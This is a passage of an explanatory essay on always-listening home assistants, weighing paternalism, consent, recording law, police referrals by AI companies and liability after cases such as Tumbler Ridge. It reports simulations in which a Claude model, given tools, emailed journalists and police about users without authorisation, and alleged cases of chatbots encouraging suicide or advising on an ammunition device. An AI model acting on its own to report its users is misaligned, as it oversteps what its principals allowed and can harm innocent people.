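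An assistant is almost never certain that someone is in danger, so Mill's argument usually supports a check-in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* changes Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge so that the man speaks only Japanese and cannot understand a warning. A *soft paternalist* would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, then let him cross if he does and still wants to. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes stop him anyway.

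The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). He preferred to read Mill as saying that people own their lives, so interfering in their private affairs resembles trespass even when it does them good. But he allowed the state to step in if a person's choice was largely involuntary, or briefly to find out whether it was. *Mill versus Paternalism* describes this as a severe weakening of the complete ban Mill intended.

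Suppose someone on the kitchen floor says, "I've hurt my wrist and I don't want anyone to come." On Feinberg's view, the assistant may ask whether they hit their head and whether they can stand. If the answers make sense, it should not intervene further. The argument covers only choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, so it does not cover someone in a block of flats who refuses help with a burning pan, because that choice also affects the neighbours.

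### Consent given in advance

People can settle some of these cases before anything goes wrong. Someone with diabetes who knows that low blood sugar makes them confused and stubborn could tell the assistant to ring their wife when it hears the signs, even if they insist that they are fine. Ulysses made a similar arrangement when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A soft paternalist can accept the arrangement with the assistant because the later refusal comes from the low blood sugar.

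Following an owner's earlier instruction is harder to justify if the owner changes their mind while thinking clearly. Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because it gives up all his future freedom at once. An instruction to an assistant gives up far less, but one the owner could never withdraw would be objectionable for a similar reason. The owner should be able to cancel the instruction, and it should name a specific danger and a specific person to call.

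The assistant would then have to judge whether someone who cancels is thinking clearly. A simpler rule is to delay cancellations by a day. Someone confused by low blood sugar could not undo the instruction during the attack, and someone who had really changed their mind would live with it for only one more day.

Most people will never leave such detailed instructions. *Paternalism* describes the view that interference is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. People who know that anyone can become depressed, for instance, might all agree to short interventions to prevent suicide. The same reasoning supports calling an ambulance for an unconscious stranger. It gives much weaker support for calling one for a 93-year-old who has told her family that she never wants to go to hospital again, because her statement is direct evidence that she would not agree.

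### The freedom to take risks

Disability advocates use the phrase *dignity of risk* for the idea that people with disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks, as others do. A man with early dementia may prefer to cook for himself and burn a pan now and then. If the assistant cuts the power to the hob every time he leaves the room, he will probably have fewer burns, but he may also stop cooking.

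In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used conversational AI for things such as health questions and company. Safeguards such as restricted answers and oversight by carers helped people with severe impairment but could limit the independence of those with mild impairment. As impairment worsened, people became less able to notice restrictions or object to them, which made conflicts between safety and autonomy harder to see.

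Given that last finding, families may be wrong to take a lack of complaints as consent. The finding is uncertain, though, because doctors and relatives spoke for 14 of the 45 people and may not have known what those people resented. The study also did not cover emergencies, where a restriction may last minutes instead of months. Still, it suggests that an assistant should not apply the same rules to everyone diagnosed with dementia.

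### The case for intervening anyway

If an assistant wrongly stays silent, the harm can be permanent, whereas a person who gets unwanted help can usually send it away. Someone who dies loses this choice and every later one, so an assistant that values autonomy has a reason to call for help when it cannot tell whether a refusal is genuine.

Using an alarm also seems to prevent long waits on the floor. In the Cambridge study, people who were alone and unable to get up used their alarms after 28 falls, and only one or two of them then lay on the floor for an hour or more. The review *Concept of the term long lie* lists dehydration, muscle breakdown, infections and a lasting fear of falling among the possible effects of lying on the floor. Of the 20 people in Cambridge who lay on the floor for at least an hour, 12 went into hospital because of a fall during the year. The woman who didn't press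 her alarm may have made a hospital stay more likely. But a serious injury can cause both a long wait and a hospital admission, so these figures can't show how many admissions an earlier call would have prevented.

Some philosophers would go further and override even a clear choice. Shafer-Landau (2005) writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Feinberg's case against paternalism once convinced him, but that he has become less sure. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, admires Feinberg's work but defends paternalism. Their debate concerns criminal law, which threatens people with punishment. A phone call is much milder, so someone who rejects paternalistic laws could still accept the call.

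After a call to emergency services, a crew may break into the home, and relatives may treat the incident as proof that an old woman should move into a care home. The case for calling is very strong when nobody answers the assistant, and fairly strong when the person seems confused. It is weak when a competent adult has answered sensible questions and told the assistant not to call. Overruling that person would also give them a good reason to unplug the assistant.

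### Guests, children and carers

The owner can agree to all of this at set-up, but a guest usually can't. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built around one main user. Such an assistant can involve other people just by sensing a room they share. It may make sensitive inferences about them or attribute their words to its main user. For example, if a guest mentions feeling suicidal, the assistant might mistake the guest for the owner and alert the owner's mother.

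A light or a spoken notice would tell guests that the assistant is listening, and the owner could switch off the microphone if they ask. But the assistant then couldn't help if someone had a heart attack or a visitor became violent. A better compromise is a guest mode that responds only to smoke alarms and direct requests for help. It protects people less than full monitoring, but guests could reasonably expect a household device to respond to those.

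Parents can consent for a small child, who benefits a lot from an assistant that notices choking. A 15-year-old has more to lose from being overheard and is more able to ask for help, so the assistant should monitor less as a child grows up. A paid carer might lose their job if they refuse to be monitored. If the family wants to protect a grandmother from falls, the assistant doesn't need to record how often her carer sits down. If the family also wants to check whether the carer mistreats her, they should say so before the carer accepts the job.

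### What recording law allows

In the United States, federal law generally forbids secretly recording a private conversation unless at least one person in it consents. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent. When the assistant's owner talks with a guest, the owner's consent satisfies the federal rule. But if two guests talk in the kitchen while the owner is in the garden, neither has consented, so recording them could break even the federal rule.

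These laws protect conversations, so they probably don't apply to a thud. It is less clear whether a device has recorded or intercepted anything if it analyses speech for a few seconds and then deletes it. Some states make exceptions for emergencies. Washington State requires only one person's consent to record a report of a fire or medical emergency. California lets someone in a conversation record it to gather evidence of certain crimes, including domestic violence. Such exceptions suit a person who already knows about the danger better than an assistant that listens for months in case danger arises.

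The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to what people do purely for personal or household purposes. This may exempt the owner of a kitchen speaker, but not the company that processes the sound. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man whose home security camera also filmed the street could not rely on the exemption. The same could apply to someone who wears a listening assistant in a café.

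The GDPR also allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which essentially means their life. For health data, the person must also be unable to consent. This rule fits an emergency call for an unconscious man well, but it is a poor justification for analysing his family's conversations during the previous year, when nobody's life was at stake. The company would need another legal basis for that, such as consent, which his guests never gave.

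### When the abuser controls the account

Consent at set-up can also come from the wrong person. Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, explain that whoever configures a smart-home device usually gets the most control over it. The account owner can add or remove users and log what others do, and an abusive partner is often the account owner. They mention a husband who secretly listened to his wife's private conversation with her mother, then confronted her about it. An assistant that summarised each day's quarrels, tears and visitors would make such spying much easier.

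The abuser may also have chosen the emergency contacts. If the assistant detects an assault and messages "family", the alert may go to his phone or his brother's. Even an alert to the victim's sister could put the victim in danger if it appears in a log that he reads. Alshehri and colleagues describe the period when a victim tries to leave as the most dangerous, because abusers often become more aggressive as they lose control. A message that reveals a plan to leave could therefore do more harm than failing to respond to a shout.

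Alshehri and colleagues suggest that devices could play a sound to reveal remote access, so that a woman in the kitchen would know when her husband was listening from work. During an attack, though, an audible alert could provoke him. The assistant could avoid most of this problem by always announcing remote listening aloud but calling for help silently.

Each adult also needs their own contacts and a private record of their calls for help, which the account's owner cannot open. This is difficult to set up if the owner has told the company that he lives alone. The assistant could detect a second regular voice and offer that person their own account, but it would have to track voices, and the offer might anger the owner.

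Even when an assistant correctly detects abuse, calling the police may not be the right response. A woman may have decided to wait until Friday to leave, when a shelter has room, and police at the door on Tuesday could ruin that plan. If she has privately told the assistant what she wants, it should normally follow her instructions. If she has given no instructions and it hears someone choking her, she may die before anyone can ask her, so it is probably riskier to wait than to call the police silently.

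### Flock's microphones in the street

Microphones in public places listen to people who had no chance to refuse. Flock Safety, an American company best known for cameras that read licence plates, also sells police microphones that detect gunshots. In October 2025, *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2025) reported that the company was adding detection of "human distress". Guariglia, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the product troubling and said it could cause problems for cities that adopted it.

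The product is appealing because someone who is attacked in the street may be unable to reach a phone, and passers-by may not call for help. People who scream for help want strangers to hear them, so passing a scream to the police fits contextual integrity better than passing on most other private sounds.

A system that listens for screams in the street has to analyse other voices too, including private conversations on a bench. Children at play and friends leaving a bar also scream, and a false alarm could send armed officers to them. A kitchen assistant can first ask whether everyone is all right, and its owner can unplug it, but pedestrians are not asked first and cannot turn off a street microphone.

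In July 2026, Flock announced that it would end the pilot (Guariglia, 2026, *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio "Distress Detection" of Human Voices*). The decision suggests that public resistance can stop distress detection even when its stated purpose is to help victims. It is not evidence that the detector was inaccurate, because a company may also withdraw a product that works if enough people object.

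### What on-device processing protects

A home assistant can avoid some of these problems by analysing sound on the device and deleting it within seconds. The company then has no archive for hackers to steal, employees to hear or courts to demand. If the assistant keeps only the last 30 seconds and sends them out only with an alert, 53 false alarms a year would send about 27 minutes of sound out of the home.

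But those 27 minutes would contain the household's loudest quarrels, worst accidents and most frightened voices. The amount also rises sharply if a small model on the device passes anything unusual to a larger one on a server. In the bedroom that Junca and Junca monitored, the screening program sent out about ten clips an hour, which would be nearly 88,000 a year.

Deleting the sound does not delete what the assistant inferred from it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses raw data, such as GPS coordinates, that can seem to escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. An assistant's note such as "woman crying, third night this week" is more revealing than most recordings, including a few seconds of unprocessed sound that may look similarly harmless. Such notes also take up almost no memory, so a promise to delete audio should cover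 them too. On-device processing does not protect the notes from someone in the home who can read them.

Short retention can also cause harm by destroying evidence that a victim of violence later needs, and it prevents the company from checking whether people dismissed real emergencies. The household could agree to keep a few seconds of audio around each alert, encrypted so that the person who needed help controls access. This works only if the assistant can identify that person.

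Even if the device protects its recordings well, a call for help will disclose something, because a dispatcher needs the address and some idea of what happened. The assistant could begin with "an adult has fallen in the kitchen and isn't answering" and release the audio only if the dispatcher asks for it. In most cases, that would keep earlier sounds private, such as an argument before the fall, but it would add a few seconds' delay when the audio matters.

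After the assistant calls the emergency services, the household no longer controls the information. The emergency service keeps a record, and in some American states the public can request 911 recordings. The neighbours see the ambulance, the crew sees the inside of the home, and if the call is about a violent quarrel, the police will probably come too.

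## When police are told about a person thought dangerous

A police referral, unlike an ambulance call, concerns someone who probably doesn't want it. In the earlier example, a man alone in his kitchen says he will hurt his brother next week. He may never act on it, but officers may question him, search his home, arrest him or use force, and he can't send them away as he could an ambulance crew.

A check-in also works much less well here than when someone may have fallen, because that person has little reason to lie when the assistant asks if they are all right. If it asks the man whether he meant what he said, he will probably say no even if he did, and a man who did mean it will then know that something is listening.

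Most of the evidence on referrals by AI companies comes from chatbots. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), but it published no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency requests for user data from authorities in the first half of the year. OpenAI therefore seems to contact the authorities far more often than they contact it, at least in emergencies.

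### From a flagged message to a courtroom

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in the handling of a conversation that is referred to police. Software scans the conversation for signs of danger (detection). Employees then read what the software flagged and decide whether to report it (review). If they do, the company sends police some or all of the conversation, often with account details (referral). Prosecutors may later use it as evidence (subsequent use).

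By the last stage, the purpose has changed from preventing harm to punishing someone. Cheon and colleagues argue that each stage therefore needs its own justification. A company may have good reason to warn the police about a message even if the message alone is a poor reason to convict its author.

On 26 September 2026, a Florida woman allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a human review team reported them, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. On 30 September, prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, which carries up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The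 sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

Those messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, so many reviewers would have reported them. But the published accounts don't show whether she had planned an attack. It is also unclear whether a message to a chatbot legally counts as a threat. Cheon and colleagues note that some threat laws are written on the assumption that the threat reached another person, or at least that another person could see it. If an employee's review were enough to meet that condition, the company's own monitoring would help make private writing a crime.

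Another Florida case, from earlier in 2026, supports referrals more strongly. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes his detailed plan to wait for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed his chats to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest in May.

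Police then visited the woman. She had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her directly, so the case didn't depend on the chats alone. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today. The file the sheriff received contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. In a case with less supporting evidence, the missing replies could matter a great deal, because a violent message may look different if the chatbot had just suggested a role-play.

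Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* that the woman's case was at least the third since August in which such a conversation reached police. Cases that reach the news usually involve an arrest, so they are a poor guide to how often referrals are mistaken. If officers visit someone, find nothing and leave, the public will rarely hear about it.

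### Eight conditions for a referral

Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging when a referral is justified. A referral that fails a *required* criterion is unjustified. A *presumptive* criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and a *recommended* one adds protection but isn't essential.

| Criterion | Strength | What it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
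| Severity | Required | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? |
| Imminence | Presumptive | Is the harm about to happen? |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? |
| Judgement | Required | Does a human decide, using facts from the conversation and deciding factors published in advance? |
| Appropriate recipient | Recommended | Do only risks to others go to the police, and self-harm to crisis services? |
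| Minimal information | Required | Does the company disclose what kinds of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? |
| Control over later use | Recommended, for the state | Is there a separate check before anyone uses the conversation to punish its author? |
| Notice | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Do users know the rules, and do they learn of a referral once the danger is over? |

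The strength of each condition comes partly from American rules on when doctors, therapists and email providers may break confidentiality to prevent harm. All of these rules require serious harm, but only California's rules for therapists require an identifiable victim. The researchers also used their own judgement. All the rules require imminence in some form, but the researchers made it presumptive because a strict requirement would miss someone who has bought a weapon and scouted a location but set no date.

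The man in the kitchen has named his brother, and the harm could be serious. But next week may not count as imminent, and he hasn't mentioned a weapon or any preparation. Under these criteria, a company should normally respond to him directly, for instance by suggesting counselling, unless he reveals more.

### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues then compared these criteria with 27 public documents from six American AI companies, collected in October 2026.

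| Company | Risks that may lead it to share a conversation | Who decides, and on what basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others | Trained staff, after reading the context |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | "Good-faith belief"; no decision-maker named |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or customers | The company's belief; no decision-maker named |
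| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, from fraud to risk of death | "Good faith belief"; no decision-maker named |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | "Good-faith belief"; no decision-maker named |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or anyone's personal safety | Not stated |

Google and xAI do not name the police as a recipient in the sharing provisions the researchers examined. Anthropic reserves the right in its consumer terms to report users to law enforcement at its "sole discretion".

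OpenAI has published the most detail. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag activity, trained staff assess it, and a small share of cases get a deeper investigation using "structured criteria". OpenAI doesn't publish those criteria but says they are flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, means or time to a chatbot. OpenAI had already written to the Canadian government after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge by someone whose account it had suspended but not reported. In that letter, it said it had loosened its criteria and promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

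Even OpenAI's narrow test may not be its only one, because its privacy policy still allows it to share conversations with governments to protect its rights or property. Cheon and colleagues assumed that the safety notice takes priority because it deals specifically with referrals, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If the privacy policy takes priority, none of the six companies limits referrals to dangers to life or physical safety.

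None of the six companies discloses which facts it uses to decide whether to report a user to police. Five promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data, but none promises to tell users after reporting them. Someone whom police investigate and clear may therefore never learn that a chatbot company reported them, and so be unable to correct anything the company misunderstood.

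These findings concern published documents, so a company's actual practice may be stricter. Three of the study's authors served as its evaluators, and all three agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. OpenAI plans to start regular safety reports in early 2027. A count of referrals would be much more useful if it came with the number that police found groundless.

### Three models and 928 doorbell videos

A home assistant with a camera would have to judge people who never typed anything to it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how three models of that time judged people in 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbells had shared publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home in or around Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York. Human annotators labelled what happened. About 39% of the videos showed a theft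 or break-in, and the rest showed people such as visitors waiting at the door.

Each model saw up to ten frames from a video and answered two questions separately, three times each: "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" Gemini 1.0 never answered yes to the first question but answered yes to the second 46% of the time. In videos with no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude 3 Sonnet in 43.0%. GPT-4's figure leaves out the roughly 80% of cases in which it refused to answer.

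Claude recommended calling the police about as often for harmless visits as for crimes. In neighbourhoods where most residents weren't white, it did so in 45.4% of answers about crimes and 45.1% of answers about harmless visits. Gemini did better, recommending a call in roughly 60% of its answers about crimes. But if one doorstep visitor in 1,000 were a criminal, fewer than one in 600 of Gemini's recommendations to call the police would be correct.

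The neighbourhood results are harder to interpret. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in mostly white areas (64.7%) than elsewhere (51.8%), so it was more likely to miss crimes in the other areas. For harmless videos, no model's rate differed significantly between the two kinds of area. But after Jain and colleagues adjusted for the activity, time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police where more residents were white. The models weren't told where any video came from, so they may have used visual clues such as the style of the houses.

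Gemini was also more likely to use phrases such as "casing the property" in mostly non-white areas, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in white ones. Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police, although the researchers had expected bias by skin tone. A company that tested only for that bias would have missed the difference between neighbourhoods.

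All three models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones. The prompts also called every visitor "an unfamiliar person", which may have made the models more suspicious. The results can't show how often today's models would make these mistakes, but the method is still useful. Before an assistant advises anyone to call the police, its developers should test it on harmless visitors from many kinds of neighbourhood.

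### School alerts, welfare checks and child-abuse reports

For years, American schools have used software that scans what students write. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee spent a night in jail after such software flagged an offensive joke in a chat with friends. In Lawrence, Kansas, software from the company Gaggle raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework.

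Those alerts covered much more than violence, and some of the alerts about other problems may have helped a student in serious distress. But the help could also be coercive. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said police had contacted at least one student because of it. The survey doesn't show how many of those contacts were mistakes.

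Police can also kill the person they were sent to protect. In 2019, a neighbour in Fort Worth, Texas, called a non-emergency police line because Atatiana Jefferson's front door was open late at night. An officer who came to check shot her dead through a window, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. The Washington Post counted 178 people whom American police shot and killed between 2019 and 2021 after being called to help them.

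Such deaths are a very small share of all visits. But officers who have read that someone owns a gun and wants to use it have more reason to expect violence than officers sent to check on an open door, so a mistaken referral could be more dangerous than an ordinary welfare check. The risk is also a good reason not to send police to people who threaten only themselves. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, and Cheon and colleagues found no evidence that this had changed.

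Laws that require people to report suspected child abuse offer better evidence on what happens when reporting expands. In 2009, Western Australia began requiring certain professionals, including doctors, teachers and police, to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues found that these professionals' reports rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, while the number that investigators substantiated rose from 160 to 327. The substantiated share fell from 24% to 13%, but investigators identified one more abused child for about every 11 extra reports, which many people would consider worthwhile.

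Extending the duty to everyone has worked less well. Some American states require all adults, not only professionals, to report suspected abuse. Grace Ho and colleagues compared these states with the rest in 2017 and found that those with the wider duty did not confirm physical abuse at a higher rate. The states differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one that follows a single place over time.

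The results may differ because a teacher knows the child and has some training, which makes their suspicion more reliable than a stranger's. An always-listening assistant hears far more of family life than a teacher does, but so far it has shown much less ability to tell danger from ordinary noise. Its reports might be about as reliable as those of untrained strangers, and there would be many more of them.

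### Models that may not report anyone themselves

AI models can now send emails and make calls, so a company could let a model contact the police directly. In simulations in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 such tools and told it to act boldly. When the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes emailed journalists and law enforcement.

Developers have since written rules against this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no established way of handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should not enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

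These rules restrict what the model does on its own initiative. They don't stop the company from scanning conversations and reporting them, as both Florida cases show. They also allow an assistant to call an ambulance if its owner set it up to do so, because the owner has authorised the call.

It makes sense to leave decisions about referrals to people, because there is usually time for them to review the case. OpenAI aims to review alerts to a user's chosen contact within an hour, which is far too slow for someone who is choking but quick enough for a threat to act next week. Reviewers can read earlier messages, notice if the user is writing a crime novel, and take responsibility for the decision. If a threat is about to be carried out, the assistant should treat the situation as a rescue of the intended victim.

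But human review is not enough by itself. Gaggle's staff also screened alerts before schools received them, and officials in Lawrence still dismissed most of the alerts that got through. A reviewer who expects blame for a missed shooting but never hears about mistaken referrals will gradually refer more people. Companies could counter this by asking police what they found in each case and telling the reviewers. They could also have a second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first decided, check a sample of cases.

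### How certain a company should be

The threshold formula gives a strong argument for referring people on weak evidence. Suppose a killing is as bad as 1,000 police visits to harmless people, and referring a would-be killer would prevent the killing half the time. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 500), or about 0.2%. If one mistaken visit in 100 ends in an arrest or injury that is as bad as 100 ordinary visits, the average harm of a mistaken visit doubles, but the threshold rises only to about 0.4%. Among people right at that threshold, police would still visit about 250 harmless people for each killer.

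Many people would accept that for a school shooting, but the company would have to recognise a 0.4% risk. This is even harder than calibrating a fall detector, because killings are extremely rare and a referral can change the outcome the company is trying to predict. If officers visit someone and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether they prevented one or bothered a harmless person. A company could therefore count every such visit as a success, even if its critics considered them all mistakes.

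A low threshold could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Cheon and colleagues cite evidence that people looked at fewer privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed mass government surveillance in 2013. Reading an article is very different from confiding in a chatbot, but therapy is a closer comparison. In a 2014 study comparing American states, Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. A comparison between states can't settle which explanation is right or rule out other causes, but the result is still a serious reason for caution.

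Suppose that talking to an assistant calms 5% of the people who would otherwise attack someone, and that referrals to the police stop another 5%. If fear of the police leads half of these people to stop confiding in the assistant, the total prevented falls from 10% to 5%, the same as with talking alone. The company would then have sent officers to many harmless people without preventing any more attacks. If only a tenth stopped confiding, talking and referrals would together still prevent 9%.

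Nobody has measured how much referrals discourage chatbot users, so the best threshold is very uncertain. A company can reduce the harm of both mistakes by looking for facts that are much more common among people who go on to attack, such as a specific victim combined with a weapon and a plan. The man who described waiting outside a gym would meet that standard, but someone who writes "I could kill my boss" after a bad day would not. Publishing the standard would reassure most people that they can talk about anger without a visit from the police.

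### Why an overheard threat is weaker evidence

A typed threat reaches the company word for word, from a known account, often with weeks of earlier messages. A threat overheard in a kitchen may come from a film, a video game, a rehearsal or a guest. People also say things aloud in anger that they would never write. Typed threats can be jokes or fiction too, but a reviewer usually has more context to recognize this.

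The assistant may also get the words or the speaker wrong. At the error rates Feng and colleagues measured in difficult conditions, an assistant that perfectly transcribed a threat made during a quarrel between two people would still attribute the threat to the wrong person about a quarter of the time. If a guest made the threat, the police might visit the account's owner.

Reviewers would need a recording to check any of this. If the assistant deletes audio within seconds, they have only the model's own summary, such as "man threatened to kill brother". Keeping months of conversation would give them better evidence but would also mean much more surveillance.

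Sound has one advantage over typed messages, which is that a microphone can pick up blows, a scream or a second voice begging someone to stop. But those sounds are evidence that someone needs help now, so they support a rescue. They are much weaker evidence of what a man alone in his kitchen will do next week. Unless someone in the home has asked it to report such threats, a home assistant should leave that remark unreported and, at most, ask him privately whether he wants to talk to someone.

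## Who is liable for a miss or a false alarm

Suppose the man who threatened his brother in the kitchen carries out the threat a week later. The brother's family will want to know why the company whose device heard the threat told nobody. If they sued, they would start at a disadvantage in most English-speaking countries, because the common law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. In 1959, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a mine operator who had allegedly talked a visitor into jumping into a deep, water-filled trench had no legal duty to pull him out.

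Germany, France and many other European countries punish people who ignore someone in obvious danger. But those laws are aimed at people who know about the emergency, and it is unclear whether a company counts as knowing what its software picked up.

Common-law courts generally impose no duty to rescue, but they make exceptions if a bystander helped to create the danger, has a special relationship with someone involved, or has undertaken to protect someone. Families suing over an unreported threat would probably rely on a special relationship. If the suit is over an undetected fall, the more promising argument is that there was an undertaking to protect the person who fell.

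### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known special relationship is the one between a therapist and a dangerous patient. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

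In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also covered therapists who should have recognised the danger but didn't, so therapists worried about being liable for failing to predict violence. A 1985 California statute narrowed the duty to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

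*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that only permit it. The other four recognise no such duty.

None of these rules was written for companies that sell always-listening speakers. A therapist has training, has met the patient and has usually heard the threat in person, while the company has a customer account and a model's guess about what was said in audio that may have come from a television. A court could extend *Tarasoff* to a company's relationship with its customer, but it would have to explain why selling someone a device makes the company responsible for what that person does to others.

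### Tumbler Ridge

American courts may soon have to decide whether an AI company can have such a duty. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI acknowledges that it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. It did not tell the police about the first account. It judged at the time that her messages did not show an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, which was its threshold for a referral. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*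 (2026).

British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging that the company's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that company leaders refused. The province claims that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). None of its allegations had then been tested in court. Other suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team for overruling advice to alert police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). By September, survivors, witnesses and families had brought 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The province's premier blamed some of the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames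 OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In a different case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it has argued directly that it had no duty to warn. It also said that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

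Moving the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada could change the outcome. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which began in British Columbia, Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a man's plan to kill sex workers, even though the conversation was legally privileged. But the court did not decide whether the psychiatrist had a duty to reveal it.

On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that most of Van Rootselaar's chats be released on 8 December, with passages about making weapons held back for now. The ruling concerned secrecy, but the chats could matter a great deal for liability, because if California's rule for therapists applied to OpenAI, the plaintiffs would have to show that Van Rootselaar had threatened someone identifiable. They would also have to show that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack almost eight months later.

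The chats may also support the argument that ChatGPT helped to create the danger. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it. If that is true, OpenAI was more than a bystander, and the rule that bystanders have no duty to rescue would protect it much less. A smart speaker that only overhears a threat does not contribute to it, so a victory for the Tumbler Ridge families might not help the brother's family.

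### Lior's narrow duty

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes that AI companies should have a limited duty to protect or warn when their systems flag a user as potentially dangerous. A company might meet this duty by restricting the account or, in extreme cases, by alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. Under this proposal, Tumbler Ridge is a relatively easy case because software had flagged the messages and people had reviewed them.

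The proposal would also cover some risks of self-harm. Lior discusses a father's suit against Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. The complaint alleges that Gemini encouraged the son to kill himself, and that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but no one restricted it. An emergency contact chosen in advance would have given Google someone to alert.

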